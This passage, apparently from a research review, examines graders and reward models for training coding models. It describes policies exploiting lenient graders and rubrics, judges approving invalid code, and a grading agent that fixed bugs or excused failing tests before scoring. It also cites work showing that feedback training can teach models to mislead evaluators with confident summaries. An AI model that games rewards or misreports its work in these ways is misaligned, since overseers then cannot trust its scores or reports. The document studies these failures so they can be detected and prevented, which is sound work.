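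In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on the best of four attempts, chosen by the interactive grader. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation, and from 1509 to 1545 points on an automated benchmark that uses the same kind of grader. Repeated runs of a single model on that benchmark differed by up to 30 points, so the human evaluation is the better evidence.

### An agent that inspects whole projects

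In some tasks, a model must build an entire project from a written description. The description leaves most of the design open, and a thorough test suite could need hundreds of tests. For these tasks, the Qwen team used an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist, examines the project, runs its own tests and gives an overall score.

To develop the agent, the team collected up to four attempts at each of 104 tasks and measured how often the agent gave its highest score to the attempt that did best on the original project's unit tests. The first instructions let the agent judge code mostly by reading it, and each later version addressed another problem with how it graded.

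| Version | What the instructions added | Picked the best attempt | Average loss in unit-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Don't repair the code, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | Read only the relevant parts of the code | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
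| 5 | Long lists of forbidden commands and further rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The grading agent sometimes fixed bugs in the project before scoring it, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. Version 3 addressed these habits.

The team concludes from the drop in version 5 that too many rules overwhelm the grading model. That is plausible, but an eight-point change on 104 tasks is only about eight tasks, and a related grading model varied by about 10 points between runs. The last column also shows no improvement from version 1 to version 4, even though the agent picked the best attempt more often, so its wrong picks must have been worse.

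A more basic limit is that the team built this agent because unit tests miss so much, but validated it against unit-test scores. Suppose one attempt passes every test but repeats the same rule in twelve files, and another fails one test but has a much better design. If the agent preferred the second, it would be marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can partly replace missing tests, but not whether it captures what tests miss. To find that out, the team would need a different standard, such as maintainers' verdicts or the amount of work later changes require.

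The agent's scores helped modestly in selecting training data. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the agent rated highly scored 23.5 on a set of whole-project tasks, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random attempts. A model trained on all 19,050 attempts scored 24.8 but took longer to train. Its scores fluctuated by two or more points between checkpoints, so the 1.9-point advantage from filtering may be partly luck.

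A grader that is good at filtering can still be bad for reinforcement learning. A filter has to keep out poor attempts but can reject some good ones too. In reinforcement learning, the grader has to give better attempts at the same task higher scores, so one that scores every attempt low is useless.

### Convincing but wrong

Grading models can misjudge code even when nobody is optimising against them. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, had a 72-billion-parameter model judge answers to 421 short programming problems without running them. Two of the models that wrote the answers had a fault of unknown cause, and about two-thirds of their answers were not valid Python, usually because of a stray closing bracket. The judge approved 60.56% of one faulty model's invalid answers, although it was given a reference solution.

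With 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one answer from this model on 96.44% of problems, almost the same as for the healthy model, while the tests accepted at least one on only 28.27%. Flawed testing explains some of this gap, because many prompts left out the function name that the tests required. But a parser would have caught the stray brackets with very little compute.

Optimisation makes these errors more important, because it searches for answers that the grader scores highly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and judge them itself. Choosing the program that the judge rated best raised the share that the judge passed from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

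Using more judges helped less than expected because their errors overlapped. About 16% of the wrong programs got past judges from all three model families or sizes that Zhou tried, 2.4 times as many as independent errors would produce. Graders that judge code by how plausible it looks tend to accept the same plausible mistakes.

A better remedy was to make the judge write its own solution before assessing the program. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the tests' pass rate from 38 to 23 percentage points. It made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method therefore depends on a judge that can solve the problem, and it's hard to see how it would work for software architecture, where two good solutions may be very different.

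Mahmoud and colleagues studied the problem during reinforcement learning, in medicine and science rather than code. They trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both graders against a panel of three leading models. The weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. In the medical run, the panel rejected 39% of the weak grader's newly credited criteria early on and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, it rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

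The graders mostly made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that the answer didn't state, or accepted content that was only roughly on the right topic. In the booking example, a grader that accepts eleven calls as the required twelve raises the reward of the incomplete attempt from 0.7 to 1, so the policy gets no extra reward for adding the missing call.

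Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. With the strong grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric that mostly lists things to include will favour long answers. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) describe a similar pattern, in which the total score rises while the scores for some qualities fall. They suggest comparing attempts on each quality separately, so that a quality with many criteria doesn't outweigh the others.

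Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, but neither method can add a criterion that nobody thought of.

### Combining graders with tests

Rajan concludes that graders should run the code, rather than rely on a model's judgment, wherever running it can settle the verdict. Rajan's model for judging new tests did better once the system had discarded tests that failed on the reference fix, but it was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be settled by running the code.

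The grader can then score what remains. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply:

r = t · (0.5 + 0.5g)

Here t is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and g is the rubric score. If both booking programs pass, their rewards are 0.85 and 0.60. A program that fails the tests gets 0 however readable it is, even if it is correct. When every program in a group passes, GRPO can magnify tiny differences in g, as it does with a small bonus for low complexity.

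In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined tests with a grader that chose the steps the model would learn from. At each step, a 36-billion-parameter agent proposed several actions, and the grader picked one. Its rubric gave equal weight to following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The researchers kept an attempt only if the final code passed the tests, then trained the agent to imitate 500 of the attempts they had kept.

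| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 36.6% |
| The same, with the best of three actions at each step | 39.3% |
| The same, with the best of five actions at each step | 42.6% |

The agent also made fewer avoidable mistakes and needed about three fewer turns per task. The grader still helped a stronger agent that solved more tasks than the grader could. That agent scored 48.0% before training, 46.8% after learning only from tests, and 50.6% after learning with the grader.

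This is the most direct evidence here that a rubric can add something to tests for repository tasks. But the grader had access to the reference fix, so it could steer the agent toward the right files using information the agent couldn't have had. Some of the gain may come from those hints instead of the rubric. The smaller differences, of two or three points on 500 tasks, could also be chance. And because the agent was trained to imitate selected attempts, it had little opportunity to learn how to exploit the grader.

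Two related systems use rubrics to reward how an agent works. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) writes a rubric for each issue, with criteria such as which functions the fix should change and how many steps it should take. This gives feedback long before the final test result, but a correct fix in an unexpected place could lose reward, as it would with overly strict tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) stops each attempt after 40 steps and rewards it using only a rubric score for those steps. It reports better final performance, with fewer tokens, than training on complete attempts and test results. This reward never checks whether the code works, so over a longer run it might favour agents that start well and finish badly.

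Grading models can also look for cheating that tests miss. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 identified attempts to game the tests on unambiguous contest problems with one false alarm and no known misses. *EvilGenie* predicts that detection will be harder in large codebases, which fits the lower detection rates Zhong and colleagues found on repository tasks.

### Learning from users' reactions

The person who asked for a program knows more about what they want than any rubric can capture. Users rarely give scores, but they often react in their next message, for example by asking the agent to undo a change. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company, then had a Qwen model label each reaction. The model had to quote evidence from the user's message and choose "neutral" when in doubt.

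After the opening request, 76.6% of the users' turns were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People seldom praise an assistant that does its job, and usually ask for the next thing. Coding mistakes caused 56.6% of the negative reactions and misunderstandings caused 21.1%. In one misunderstanding, the assistant changed a button in a list when the user meant the one in a popup. Asking which button the user meant could have prevented that, and a hidden test written from the same short request might not have caught it. Work that nobody had asked for, such as changing a page's colours, caused 6.3% of the negative reactions.

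To train on these labels, the team treated the assistant's whole response to one request as a span. For each span, it calculated:

a = Σ (log p − log p₀) − z

The sum runs over the span's tokens. Here p is the probability the model now gives a token, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and z is a running average of this sum across recent spans. Training raises a for spans users approved of and lowers it for spans they rejected. The model imitates neutral spans.

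Compared with imitating all the conversations equally, this method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Rejected work still contained useful material. In a simpler method that only changed how strongly the model imitated each span, giving rejected spans no weight lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%.

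Both models learned from the same conversations, so these gains show that the labels contain useful information. But SWE-bench Verified scores models by tests, so the gains don't show that the model learned preferences that tests leave out. The team also had a model grade the agents' behaviour, and the largest improvements were in efficiency and communication on tasks the agents failed to solve. This measure is closer to what users care about, though it again relies on a grading model.

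User feedback also has biases of its own:

- Senior engineers notice different problems from beginners, and they all work for one company.
- A neutral message can mean that the user is satisfied, or hasn't found the bug yet. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, so many design problems would have appeared too late to affect the labels.
- Users can be wrong. The labelling model considered 98.9% of their judgements reasonable, but it saw only a shortened conversation and didn't run the code.

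The Qwen team considers this feedback fairly robust because users judge whether the work was useful to them. That may hold for recorded conversations, since the policy can't influence replies that users have already given. The team would like to move toward learning from users continuously, which would remove this protection. Zhou cites studies in which people preferred convincing answers to correct ones and in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators. A coding agent could similarly learn to prevent complaints by writing confident summaries.

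### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep updating the verifier along with the policy. A fixed reward can fail because the policy learns to exploit it, or because every attempt gets a similar score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

The growth in page length and the rising error rate of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader support the first part of this argument. So does the Qwen team's monitor for shortcuts, which needed new patterns as the policy changed. But exploitation of the strong grader in the medical experiment did not increase over the whole run. A fixed reward can therefore last for at least one training run if it is accurate enough, although a stronger policy might have found more of its errors.

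The claim doesn't hold for every reward. The rules of chess never changed while AlphaZero trained, and a proof checker doesn't become less accurate when a better model writes the proofs. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as specified. But that limit is the same however capable the model is, and Dafny can still prove a particular leap-year function correct. The claim is much more convincing for rewards that stand in for something nobody can define exactly, such as good design.

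Better models can also leave less room for exploitation. On tasks with a correct answer, Zhou shows that a judge's pass rate can exceed the true rate by at most the share of wrong answers. If a model improves from 30% to 90% correct on the same problems, the largest possible gap falls from 70 percentage points to 10. The rewards then become too similar to train on before they do much harm. Developers usually respond by choosing harder problems, which makes a larger gap possible again, so the Qwen team's advice may still be right in practice.

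The team's experiments mostly compare results with and without a monitor or an interactive grader. A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy, one with a frozen grader and one with a grader that developers keep updating, and have people judge both.

An updated grader also has to be checked. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether model-written rubrics reward false answers on tasks that have no honest solution. For one set of 45 rubrics, the measured failure rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending only on the settings of the final check. If a developer changes the grader during training and the scores go up, the policy may have improved or the new grader may be more lenient. To tell which, the developer needs a measure that stays the same, such as a fixed sample of work that people have already judged.
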